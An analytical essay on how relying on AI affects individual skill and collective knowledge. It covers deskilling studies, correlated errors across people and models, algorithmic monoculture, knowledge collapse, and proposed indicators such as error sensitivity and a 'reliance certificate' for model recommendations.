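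About four fifths of the AI users seemed to be having AI do their homework, since they finished it unusually fast and got high marks. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams. The estimates assume that both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. If students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, some of the estimated decline would be due to that loss of interest. The estimated fall in monthly exam scores is also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that when measured within single subjects.

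### Telling a lasting loss from the cost of removing a tool

Trattner separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. In simplified form:

Epistemic transfer effect = later unaided score after practising with AI − later unaided score after a comparison activity

Tool-removal cost = present score with AI − present score without it, for people with the same history

Suppose people who practised judging news stories with AI score 85 with it and 65 without it. Removing the AI lowers their score by 20 points. If people who practised without AI also score 65 on the later unaided test, the transfer effect is zero, because practising with AI left the first group no worse than the second at judging stories unaided.

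People who practise with AI and then score below those who practised unaided may have learned less, rather than lost a skill they once had. To show a loss, researchers need to know how well the AI users performed before they started using it, and how similar people without AI changed over the same period.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the other studies to measuring judgment itself. Discussing news items with an AI improved people's judgments by 21 percent, but over four weeks their unaided performance on new items fell by 15.3 percent. The study had no group that went without AI, so tiredness or harder items could explain the fall. None of these studies combines random assignment, experienced professionals and years of use, the combination that would best test the argument.

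### Skills that nobody needs to keep

Even if AI erodes skills, the benefits may outweigh the loss. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Appiah argues that most deskilling is harmless in the long run. Sailors gave up reading the stars when they got sextants, and few people miss doing long division on paper. He thinks that often only some people need to keep a skill in reserve, and notes that the US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation in case satellite positioning fails.

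Appiah also cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection rates in colonoscopy by roughly 20 percent. If AI had raised the Polish doctors' original rate by that much, they would have found adenomas in about 34 percent of patients. Patients would then have been better off overall as long as AI was available for more than about half of colonoscopies, even with an unaided rate of 22.4 percent. But with AI the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, fewer than before it arrived, though differences between patients could also explain this. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from AI, and when a tool doesn't improve detection, any loss of unaided skill leaves patients worse off overall.

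The conference paper *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes that people should at least keep the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions about their lives and taking part in democratic decisions. This explains why using a pocket calculator seems harmless but asking a chatbot whom to date does not. But this standard hardly covers a pharmacist's ability to check drug interactions, which patients still depend on.

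### Whether people can oversee work they cannot do

A better reason to keep a skill is that someone needs it to oversee the AI. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators become less prepared to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls it the irony of automation.

Relying on AI weakens people's judgment less when they can check its work without redoing it. A mathematician can rely on a proof checker without being able to write the proof, as long as she understands the theorem. A hospital manager can read an audit of a drug-interaction tool without knowing pharmacology. In these cases, people can still oversee AI after losing the skill it replaces, though someone must still build the checker or conduct the audit.

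An endoscopist can notice that AI has missed a polyp only by seeing the polyp herself, which is the skill the AI replaces. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same concern about ultrasound trainees, who may never learn enough to recognise when AI is wrong, though it notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

Much office work falls between these cases. Appiah describes a 2024 study in which programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. He sees this as a shift in skill from producing work to judging it, but adds that people must already be competent to work with AI. Two experiments cited by Contractor and Reyes are consistent with that warning. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, and developers who used AI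 to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on an unaided test. These results suggest that people who already have a skill may be safer than those still learning it. But the experiments tested people's own work, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight.

### Being right today and able to leave tomorrow

If autonomy includes the capacity to stop relying on a source, a person can lose some of it while her answers improve. When the pharmacist could get 70 percent of questions right alone, giving up a tool that was 95 percent accurate would have lowered her accuracy by 25 percentage points. Once she can only guess, and gets 50 percent right, giving it up would lower her accuracy by 45 points. If she learned from an audit that the tool had become worse, she might still have to use it because she had nothing better.

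*AI Debris* (2026) argues that an organisation that removes an AI system does not automatically regain the human expertise the system displaced, because skilled staff may have left and taken unwritten knowledge with them. Individuals may recover a skill more easily, as the Norwegian doctors' results weakly suggest, but only if they had it before using AI.

A pharmacist who relies on AI may misjudge how well she would manage without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a game holding 27.3 of 64 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for people without it. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success significantly higher than the other group rated its own. A pharmacist with the same false impression would see no need to practise until she had to work without the tool.

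## How reliance that is sensible for each person can make a society fragile

People can lose something by relying on AI even if none of them loses a skill or makes a bad decision. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On a typical question, about 800 people are right, and the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in 10⁹⁰.

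Then everyone adopts the same AI system, which is right 95 percent of the time, and accepts all its answers. Each person now gets 50 questions wrong instead of 200, so nobody has a reason to go back to judging alone. But all 1,000 people get the same 50 questions wrong, so nobody can point out the mistakes.

The change is a clear improvement if each answer affects only the person who asked. It can be a loss if people vote on decisions, if they find mistakes by comparing answers, or if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose the 1,000 people face one question a day, and everyone who gets it wrong needs treatment at a hospital that can take 250 patients a day. Before they adopt the AI, about 200 people need treatment each day, and the hospital can treat them all. Afterwards, nobody needs treatment on 95 percent of days, but on the other 5 percent all 1,000 people do, and the hospital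 turns away 750 of them.

### How independent people were before AI

The example is too favorable to people who judge alone. It relies on the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the two conditions are in tension. For example, people often become more competent by reading the same good newspapers and learning from the same teachers, which also leads them to make the same mistakes.

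Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually share a body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible.

Suppose the newspapers that all 1,000 people read are misleading on 10 percent of questions. Each person is right 35 percent of the time on those questions and 85 percent of the time on the rest, which still averages 80 percent. The majority is now wrong on 10 percent of questions, twice as often as the AI. If these people all adopt the AI, both the majority and each person will be right more often.

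In that case, the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose instead that people are right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 65 percent on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 80 percent and the correlation is still 0.14, but the majority is almost never wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Kaniovski with the general point that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how accurate a majority will be. Researchers also need to know whether there are questions that most people get wrong.

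People rarely adopt a source all at once. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses a standard model in which each person copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. The table applies this model with the AI as the leader and returns to the original assumption that people's own errors are independent of one another's and of the AI's.

| Share of answers copied from the AI | Each person's accuracy | People who are right when the AI is wrong | How often the majority is wrong |
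|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 800 | Almost never |
| 20% | 83% | 640 | Almost never |
| 50% | 87.5% | 400 | 5% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 80 | 5% |
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 5% |

Each person becomes more accurate as they copy more answers from the AI, but once people copy more than 37.5 percent of their answers, most of them will be wrong when the AI is wrong. This limit is lower if the AI tends to fail on questions that people also find hard. For example, it is about 17 percent if people judging alone are right only 60 percent of the time when the AI is wrong.

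### Whether several models would keep errors apart

People could try to avoid this by using different AI models, but tests with multiple-choice questions have found that models often share mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared mistakes in forecasts. He gave 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts did not reveal them. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

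The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The average barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably learned in training. He cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. A standard formula shows what such correlations do to an average of several forecasts:

Equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

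At the models' average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro says 1.3). But 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to only about five, so human crowds are also much less diverse than their size suggests.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. By this measure, two people who give a 50 percent chance of heads before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has misjudged anything. A fair comparison with humans would use individual forecasters on the same questions. However, all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is separate evidence of a shared bias. The models could have avoided some of their errors, since Metaculus's human crowd was much more accurate than any of them, though the crowd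 could revise its forecasts as news came in.

Spiro then tested whether the models' biases had reached human forecasters. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before that month with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After he allowed for the movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved only about 2 percent of the way to the models' forecasts, which was not significantly different from zero. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. It also covered experienced forecasters only a few months after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary users respond to chatbots now.

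In a third study, Spiro compared biases across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the human crowd tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" in the same areas as the models (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with five areas and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. If so, AI would tend to err where human judgment is also weak, and the lower limit of 17 percent would be closer to the truth than 37.5 percent.

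### When a more accurate shared source makes decisions worse

A shared source can do harm even if there is no question that everyone gets wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or using an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

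Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study then gives these average values for the person each firm hires:

| Rankings the firms use | Firm with an evaluator | Firm with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
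| Both use evaluators | 62.1 | – |
| One uses each | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get with two evaluators. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, the second firm repeats the mistake, whereas a fresh ranking might catch it. The firms' combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

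Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some algorithm creates such a trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If the algorithm is accurate enough, however, it makes both firms better off.

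Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that each do what is best for themselves still get at least half of the most they could get together, however many firms and sources of advice there are. They call this reassuring, though losing half would be a disaster for most industries. In the example with three candidates, the loss is only about 1 percent. The guarantee holds only if each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If there is no limit on how systematically biased the sources can be, there is also no limit on the loss.

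These results concern people who compete for the same things. When two patients ask about their medicines, one can use the right answer without making it less useful to the other. But scientists who ask the same AI which hypothesis to test next are more like the firms, because a second team usually learns less by repeating the first team's choice than by testing a different one.

### Fewer people who find things out

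So far we have treated the AI's accuracy as fixed, but AI systems learn much of what they know from people's work, and people may do less of that work if they can ask an AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this danger. In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn gain both. But the general knowledge they add mostly benefits others, so they ignore that benefit when they decide how much effort to make. The AI advises them on their circumstances, which gives them less reason to learn.

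General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. In simplified form:

Knowledge next period = 1 ÷ (rate of change + 1 ÷ (knowledge now + what people's efforts add))

The outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles above zero, but at a lower level the more accurate the AI is. If effort falls by more than 4 percent, general knowledge drops to zero once the AI passes a certain accuracy. In both cases, a modest improvement in the AI can make people better off, but a very accurate AI makes them worse off in the long run.

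A threshold of 4 is high, since it means people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by a tenth. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the real figure for this model. It also calls the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge increasingly hard to believe. Axiom's AI agents exposed errors in published proofs when they formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version of the model in which AI produces some general knowledge, where knowledge can still fall a long way but not to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations do not overlap, and argues that making them overlap would change its results about stability.

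The MIT Stone Center uses the model to support a drastic policy of a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* considers deliberately imprecise AI mostly infeasible, but agrees with the other recommendation drawn from the model, to strengthen the institutions that collect and test human knowledge. Stronger institutions would help even if the danger of collapse is small.

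Some evidence suggests that people already contribute less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But if chatbots have mainly taken over routine questions, the loss of new knowledge may be smaller than the loss of activity.

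Scarcity might also encourage people to start learning again. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, by Hila, describes how people who outsource their reasoning could leave AI with less human knowledge to draw on, and says that if this knowledge stagnated, people would have new reasons to think for themselves. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, the opposite happens, because people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own circumstances and so give up more easily. Which is right may vary by field. A programmer whose chatbot cannot fix a new bug has a strong reason to investigate it, but someone who has never learned chemistry may not know where to begin.

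An older puzzle about copying, Rogers' paradox, suggests that recovery could still leave people no better off. Copying takes less effort than learning, so it spreads. But as fewer people learn, the copied information becomes more outdated, until copying is no more useful than learning was. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which the paradox persists when people can also copy from an AI. People escape it if they learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. But they must first notice the failure, and people in experiments with chatbots often did not.

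### Checks that everyone leaves to someone else

One person's check can protect everyone who relies on the same answer, which gives each of them a reason to let someone else do it. Suppose a check takes two minutes, and an undetected mistake would cost each person an average of 20 minutes. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If people cannot coordinate, and each checks just often enough that checking and not checking are equally worthwhile, larger groups do worse:

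| People who rely on the answer | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 10% |

Real people may be more public-spirited than this, and some enjoy finding mistakes. Wikipedia's few checkers protect every reader, but only one user may ever see a particular chatbot answer, so she can't assume that someone else would have noticed a mistake in it.

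Professionals can also leave checking to one another. Hila describes chains of dependence in which commuters rely on engineers, who rely on equations that others have tested. He argues that these chains work only if people apply high standards in their own field and keep assessing how well other fields maintain theirs. Suppose a pharmacist trusts an AI tool because the hospital approved it, the hospital approved it because the regulator had no complaints, and the regulator had no complaints because pharmacists trusted the tool. Each has a reason to trust the next. But unlike Hardwig's chains of trust, which end with someone who has the evidence, this one is circular, and nobody in it has examined the tool's answers.

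### AI output that comes back as evidence

An unchecked error can also gain support as it spreads. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent writing a report on market sentiment. The agent finds a fictional story on social media about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other AI systems then repeat the report. Agents could also make trades that seem to confirm it. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, warn of "epistemic drift" without defining the term, but this kind of feedback is one of the main risks they describe.

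*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models the feedback between people's beliefs and an AI's answers. Each person starts with one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages their own belief with those of people they listen to. The AI averages everyone's beliefs, giving some people more weight than others, and people include its answer in their next average. The best possible result is the plain average of all the original evidence. A large, close-knit group can pull the result away from that average because its members keep hearing their own views repeated.

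If the AI updates slowly, a range of weights improves the result across many social networks. If it updates too fast, no such range exists, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. AIs that each learn from a local community or a single topic do better, and replacing them with one global AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. The model leaves out new evidence, such as published accounts that make a false rumour about a company's collapse easier to correct.

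The returning material may not look like AI output. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in her own words. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, but a chatbot that later cites it would be citing a chatbot's opinion. Journalists have long copied from the same search results, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce such articles in bulk.

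A society can also lose knowledge without believing anything false. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses "knowledge collapse" as the researcher Andrew Peterson does, to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. If chatbots always recommend the same ten films, each recommendation may be good and people may still forget other films. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using a variety of models reduces the problem.

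Marchal and colleagues propose two kinds of protection. The first is a provenance system in which AI agents carry verifiable credentials and sign what they produce, so that others can trace each step. Readers could then see that ten articles came from one model and count them as one source. But the journalist's article would carry no such signature. Marchal and colleagues accept that provenance shows who produced something, not whether it is true. They add that the system needs wide adoption, could help governments or companies watch people, and might lead readers to doubt genuine material that lacks a label.

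Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them. After an error had spread elsewhere, people could compare AI answers with a sanctuary. People would still need to do research, because even a perfect record of today's medicine will gradually go out of date. They therefore want more support for the academics, journalists and librarians who produce and check knowledge.

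### The case for a common source

The best argument for relying on one accurate source is that most people never had a crowd of independent experts to consult. Someone who cannot afford a doctor gains a lot when her accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent. In the town with misleading newspapers, the shared AI also halves the majority's errors. Sharing a source is almost harmless if it is accurate enough, as calculators are.

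A shared source is also easier to correct. If users find half of the AI's 50 errors and its maker fixes them, each of the 1,000 people gets 25 more questions right. Without the AI, someone would have to find and persuade a different group of 200 people for each question. Marchal and colleagues suggest that AI could help by checking facts on a large scale or by arguing against a group's consensus.

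This argument works only if somebody finds the errors. If a person is right 80 percent of the time and an AI is right 95 percent of the time, the AI is right in 83 percent of their disagreements. She is sensible to defer and may see no point in mentioning that she disagreed. But reporting her disagreement would be useful to others. Dellsén similarly argues that a doctor should report her own diagnosis even if she privately gives weight to a colleague's.

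Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people record their own answers before they see the AI's. If their errors are independent, about 20 of them will disagree with the AI when it is right and about 80 when it is wrong. An organisation that investigated every question with more than 50 disagreements would find almost all the AI's errors. The 100 people could still act on the AI's answers, so they would lose only the time spent recording their own, and someone would probably have to pay them for that time.

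The alarm would fail if the same misleading evidence had reached both the AI and the 100 people. If only about 35 of them were right when the AI was wrong, too few would disagree to start an investigation. Adding another 100 people who had read the same newspapers would not help. The organisation would do better to pay a few people to get their own evidence, for example by running a laboratory test or phoning an election office.

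## Which properties could be measured

An organisation can learn something about people's reliance on an AI by counting how many of them disagree with it. Researchers could also measure the other properties that separate good reliance from bad. The table lists a possible indicator for each property and an easy way to get a misleading result.

| Property | Indicator | How to collect it | Scale | What would fool it |
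|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing errors | Error sensitivity | Plant wrong answers among right ones | About 1,100 responses to wrong answers per group | Planted errors that look fake |
| Admitting ignorance | Rate of "I don't know" without AI and with it | Give AI to a random half of the participants | Several hundred people | Questions that AI answers well |
| Ability to re-check | Share of answers that people can test elsewhere, and the minutes it takes | Time people as they check a random sample of answers | Several hundred answers per subject | Links that don't support the answer |
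| Recourse | Share of reported errors corrected within 30 days | Report known errors, then ask again in several wordings | Dozens of errors per company | A fix for the reported wording only |
| Retained judgment | Change in unaided scores, compared with people who don't use AI | Test both groups without AI, for years | Several hundred people per occupation | People who don't try on the test |
| Independence of errors | Share of questions that most people get wrong | Ask everyone the same questions and let them use their usual sources | About 1,000 people and several hundred questions | Questions that are hard for everyone |

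### Collecting the data

With 1,100 responses, researchers can estimate the share of wrong answers a group accepts to within about 3 percentage points. An individual's share is much harder to estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. These group differences are large, but if one radiologist followed 6 of the 12 wrong suggestions, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent.

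Airports already plant errors. Security officers rarely see a real weapon, so many X-ray machines insert stored images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. Under EU rules, officers who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes an airport where officers caught 88 percent of the planted weapons. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images and found 34 percent unrealistic in some way. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie where no terrorist would hide it. An officer who learned to spot such flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon. An officer who stopped every bag would catch 100 percent, so error sensitivity also counts the right answers that people reject.

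Chatbot answers are harder to score than readings of X-ray images. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that an answer may be partly right, and that a user may accept one part and doubt another. Researchers should therefore count claims rather than whole answers. Some questions, such as whether a town should close its centre to cars, have no agreed answer, so researchers can't insert a wrong one to see whether users accept it. For personal advice, the paper suggests asking people days or weeks later whether they achieved what they wanted.

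The rate of "I don't know" depends heavily on how researchers ask. Even among people without AI, it ranged from 17 to 44 percent across the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The lowest rates came from the experiment that also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged them to guess. Rates are therefore informative only when compared within one study. The questions must also include some that AI answers well and some that it answers badly, because a sensible user will say "I don't know" less often when AI can supply the answer but should still say it when AI can't.

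To measure re-checking, researchers need to know whether people can check an answer, how long checking takes and whether they do it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people using software that helped them check claims in articles took an average of 24.3 minutes to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking AI answers about science news. Participants judged the answers, 30 percent of which were wrong, using the whole article, the three most relevant passages or an explanation by a language model. The researchers recorded how long each judgment took and whether it was correct, so they could identify a method that was fast but misleading.

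People's own reports are a poor substitute for such records. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and about three quarters of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least some of the time. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on or hovered over references less than 25 percent of the time with every chatbot tested. These findings are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check "some of the time". *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) pairs a questionnaire with a task in which people mark 12 chatbot statements as correct, incorrect or unsure, and can open a source link for each. Researchers can then see whether people who say they think critically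 about AI behave differently in the task.

The speed of corrections can also mislead. Wikipedia's editors missed most of the planted falsehoods but quickly fixed the ones they caught. An average correction time that leaves out uncorrected errors makes a source look better than it is, so the table uses the share corrected within 30 days. Testers also need to ask a chatbot the question in several new wordings, because the company may have fixed only the answer they reported. The share corrected doesn't measure whether anyone compensates people who were harmed.

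### Doctors, calculators, gurus and rumours

Researchers can test an indicator's known-groups validity by applying it to people whose reliance is plainly good or plainly bad. The indicator should classify a patient's reliance on a good doctor and an engineer's reliance on a calculator as healthy, and people's reliance on a guru or a rumour as unhealthy. The table shows the results each indicator would probably give.

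| Indicator | Patient with a good doctor | Engineer with a calculator | Follower of a guru | Believer of a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error sensitivity | Low | Fairly low | Low | Low |
| Drop in "I don't know" | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Re-check route | A second doctor | A second calculator | Only other followers | Only people who heard the same rumour |
| Correction of errors | Usually | Hardly ever needed | Guru admits none | Nobody to report them to |
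| Loss if the source disappears | Large | Large | None, or a gain | None, or a gain |
| Mistakes that most people share | Few | Almost none | Many | Many |

Re-check routes, corrections and shared mistakes correctly distinguish warranted reliance from reliance that costs people their own judgment. The drop in "I don't know" doesn't distinguish them. Error sensitivity hardly does, since a patient is unlikely to notice her doctor's mistakes, and LaCour and colleagues found that most students missed a calculator's smaller errors.

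Measuring how much people would lose if the source disappeared would make the patient's reliance look more harmful than that of the guru's followers. She would lose the most because her doctor is good, while the followers might do better without their guru. The earlier table therefore measures retained judgment by the change in people's unaided scores. The patient hasn't lost any skill by relying on a doctor, because she never knew much medicine.

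Error sensitivity is more useful when combined with the source's error rate. Suppose the doctor is wrong 3 percent of the time and the patient notices a tenth of the mistakes, while the guru is wrong 40 percent of the time and his followers notice none. Out of every 1,000 answers, the patient accepts 27 wrong ones and the followers accept 400. The engineer accepts fewer than one wrong answer per million.

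This comparison puts the groups in the right order, but mainly because their sources differ in accuracy. A test that used only these four groups would be too easy, because any measure of source quality would pass. Researchers should add pairs of people who use the same source, such as the careful and careless patients who asked a chatbot about their medicines. Both receive equally accurate answers, so only an indicator that measures their behaviour, such as error sensitivity, can tell them apart.

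Comparing known groups is one of several ways to test construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Content validity is the degree to which a test contains the right material, so planted errors should resemble the errors that AI systems make. This can be hard to achieve, as the unrealistic X-ray images show.

A measure has nomological validity if it relates to other things as theory predicts. People who know a subject should notice more errors in it. The experienced radiologists resisted more of the wrong suggestions, and students with better numeracy were more likely to doubt the rigged calculator, so error sensitivity does fairly well on this test.

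Discriminant validity means that a measure differs from other things it could be confused with. The calculator study showed that noticing errors is distinct from using a tool less. Noticing errors is also distinct from trust. Raees and Papangelis explain that someone may report great trust in a system merely because it agrees with her.

In LaCour and colleagues' second study, students who had doubted an earlier wrong answer were not significantly more likely to doubt a later one, although in the third study they were. One or two planted errors may therefore reveal little about a person. Across all three studies, students who became suspicious used the calculator as often as before. If autonomy includes knowing when to stop relying on a source, researchers should also record what people do after they notice an error.

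### A reliance certificate for single answers

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) applied all these kinds of test to their own measure, the "reliance certificate". It grades a single recommendation from a language model by whether the model's answer changes when the question is changed. They use "warrant" to mean how widely a recommendation is supported, which is narrower than its usual meaning in philosophy. The certificate has four tiers of tests, shown here for the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

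| Tier | What changes | Example | Grade if the model changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Ask again ten times | No Warrant |
| 1 | Only the wording | Ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| 2 | The question becomes narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The question becomes broader or moves to a related case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that passes every tier gets Strong Warrant. One reversal is enough to fail a tier, and passing a later tier can't make up for failing an earlier one. In the main experiment, a full certificate took about 30 extra queries.

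Vardi and Sedoc tried this with seven models on 100 either/or questions from 22 topics. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers received Strong Warrant on 36 questions and No Warrant on 25, while answers from a small Llama model received No Warrant on 81. All seven models received Strong Warrant on whether a train or a motorcycle is safer, and No Warrant on whether AI could more easily do the job of a software developer or a financial analyst.

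In a test of content validity, 18 people compared 24 original questions with altered versions. For 23 of the 24, most agreed that the change was of the intended kind.

The known-groups test used 40 more questions in ten sets of four, with one question for each expected grade. Experts had written the sets or confirmed the expected grades before any model answered. With grades numbered from 0 (No Warrant) to 3 (Strong Warrant), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0 across the four groups, from the lowest expected grade to the highest. The average never fell from one group to the next for any of the six models tested, and the upward trend was statistically significant for all except GPT-4.1 nano, which received No Warrant on 36 of the 40 questions. Depending on the model, 30 to 60 percent of the grades matched the expected grade exactly.

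To test nomological validity, Vardi and Sedoc predicted that people would agree more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. They collected about 21 human answers to each of the 100 questions. The correlation between agreement and warrant was positive for all seven models and significant for six, reaching at most 0.59. It remained after they controlled for response time, so differences in question difficulty don't seem to fully explain it.

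They tested discriminant validity by asking the models to rate their confidence. Grades and confidence had correlations from 0.22 to 0.64, but they often differed. Two models rated their confidence at 100 percent on whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their answers when asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its confidence at only 45 percent on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but never changed its answer.

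The certificate could help the woman with the painkiller if she asked which of two to take. If it showed that the model would recommend the other one to people with kidney disease, she would learn that kidney disease affects the choice, which she might not have known to mention.

But the certificate only tests the model, so a careful patient and a careless one would get the same certificate for the same answer, even if only the careful one read the certificate. All the tests also go through the model that gave the answer, so they don't give the patient an independent way to check it.

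A model can also be consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model, which never changes its answer, could earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation. They add that a limited set of altered questions can make warrant look stronger than it is, because the set may omit the question that would have changed the answer. A rumour that a model had learned from many texts would also earn Strong Warrant.

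Human agreement can't rule this out, because people and models can share a mistake. Disagreement between them is also hard to interpret. People were almost evenly split on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while both Claude models received Strong Warrant. The models may have been right and many of the people uninformed. The certificate is therefore useful for finding unstable answers, but a stable answer still needs an independent check.

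### Two towns that use AI equally often

Suppose two towns, Alder and Birch, each have 1,000 adults who ask the same AI 20 questions a week, and it answers correctly 95 percent of the time. A survey that counts use would show no difference between the towns, but the other indicators would show one.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per person per week | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers accepted | 96% | 99% |
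| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 95% |
| Error sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" on questions that AI answers badly, without AI | 30% | 30% |
| "I don't know" on the same questions, with AI | 25% | 2% |
| Answers that people can check within five minutes | 80% | 30% |
| Reported errors corrected within 30 days | 90% | 20% |
| Change in unaided score over two years, compared with non-users | −2 points | −20 points |
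| Questions that most people get wrong | Under 1% | 5% |

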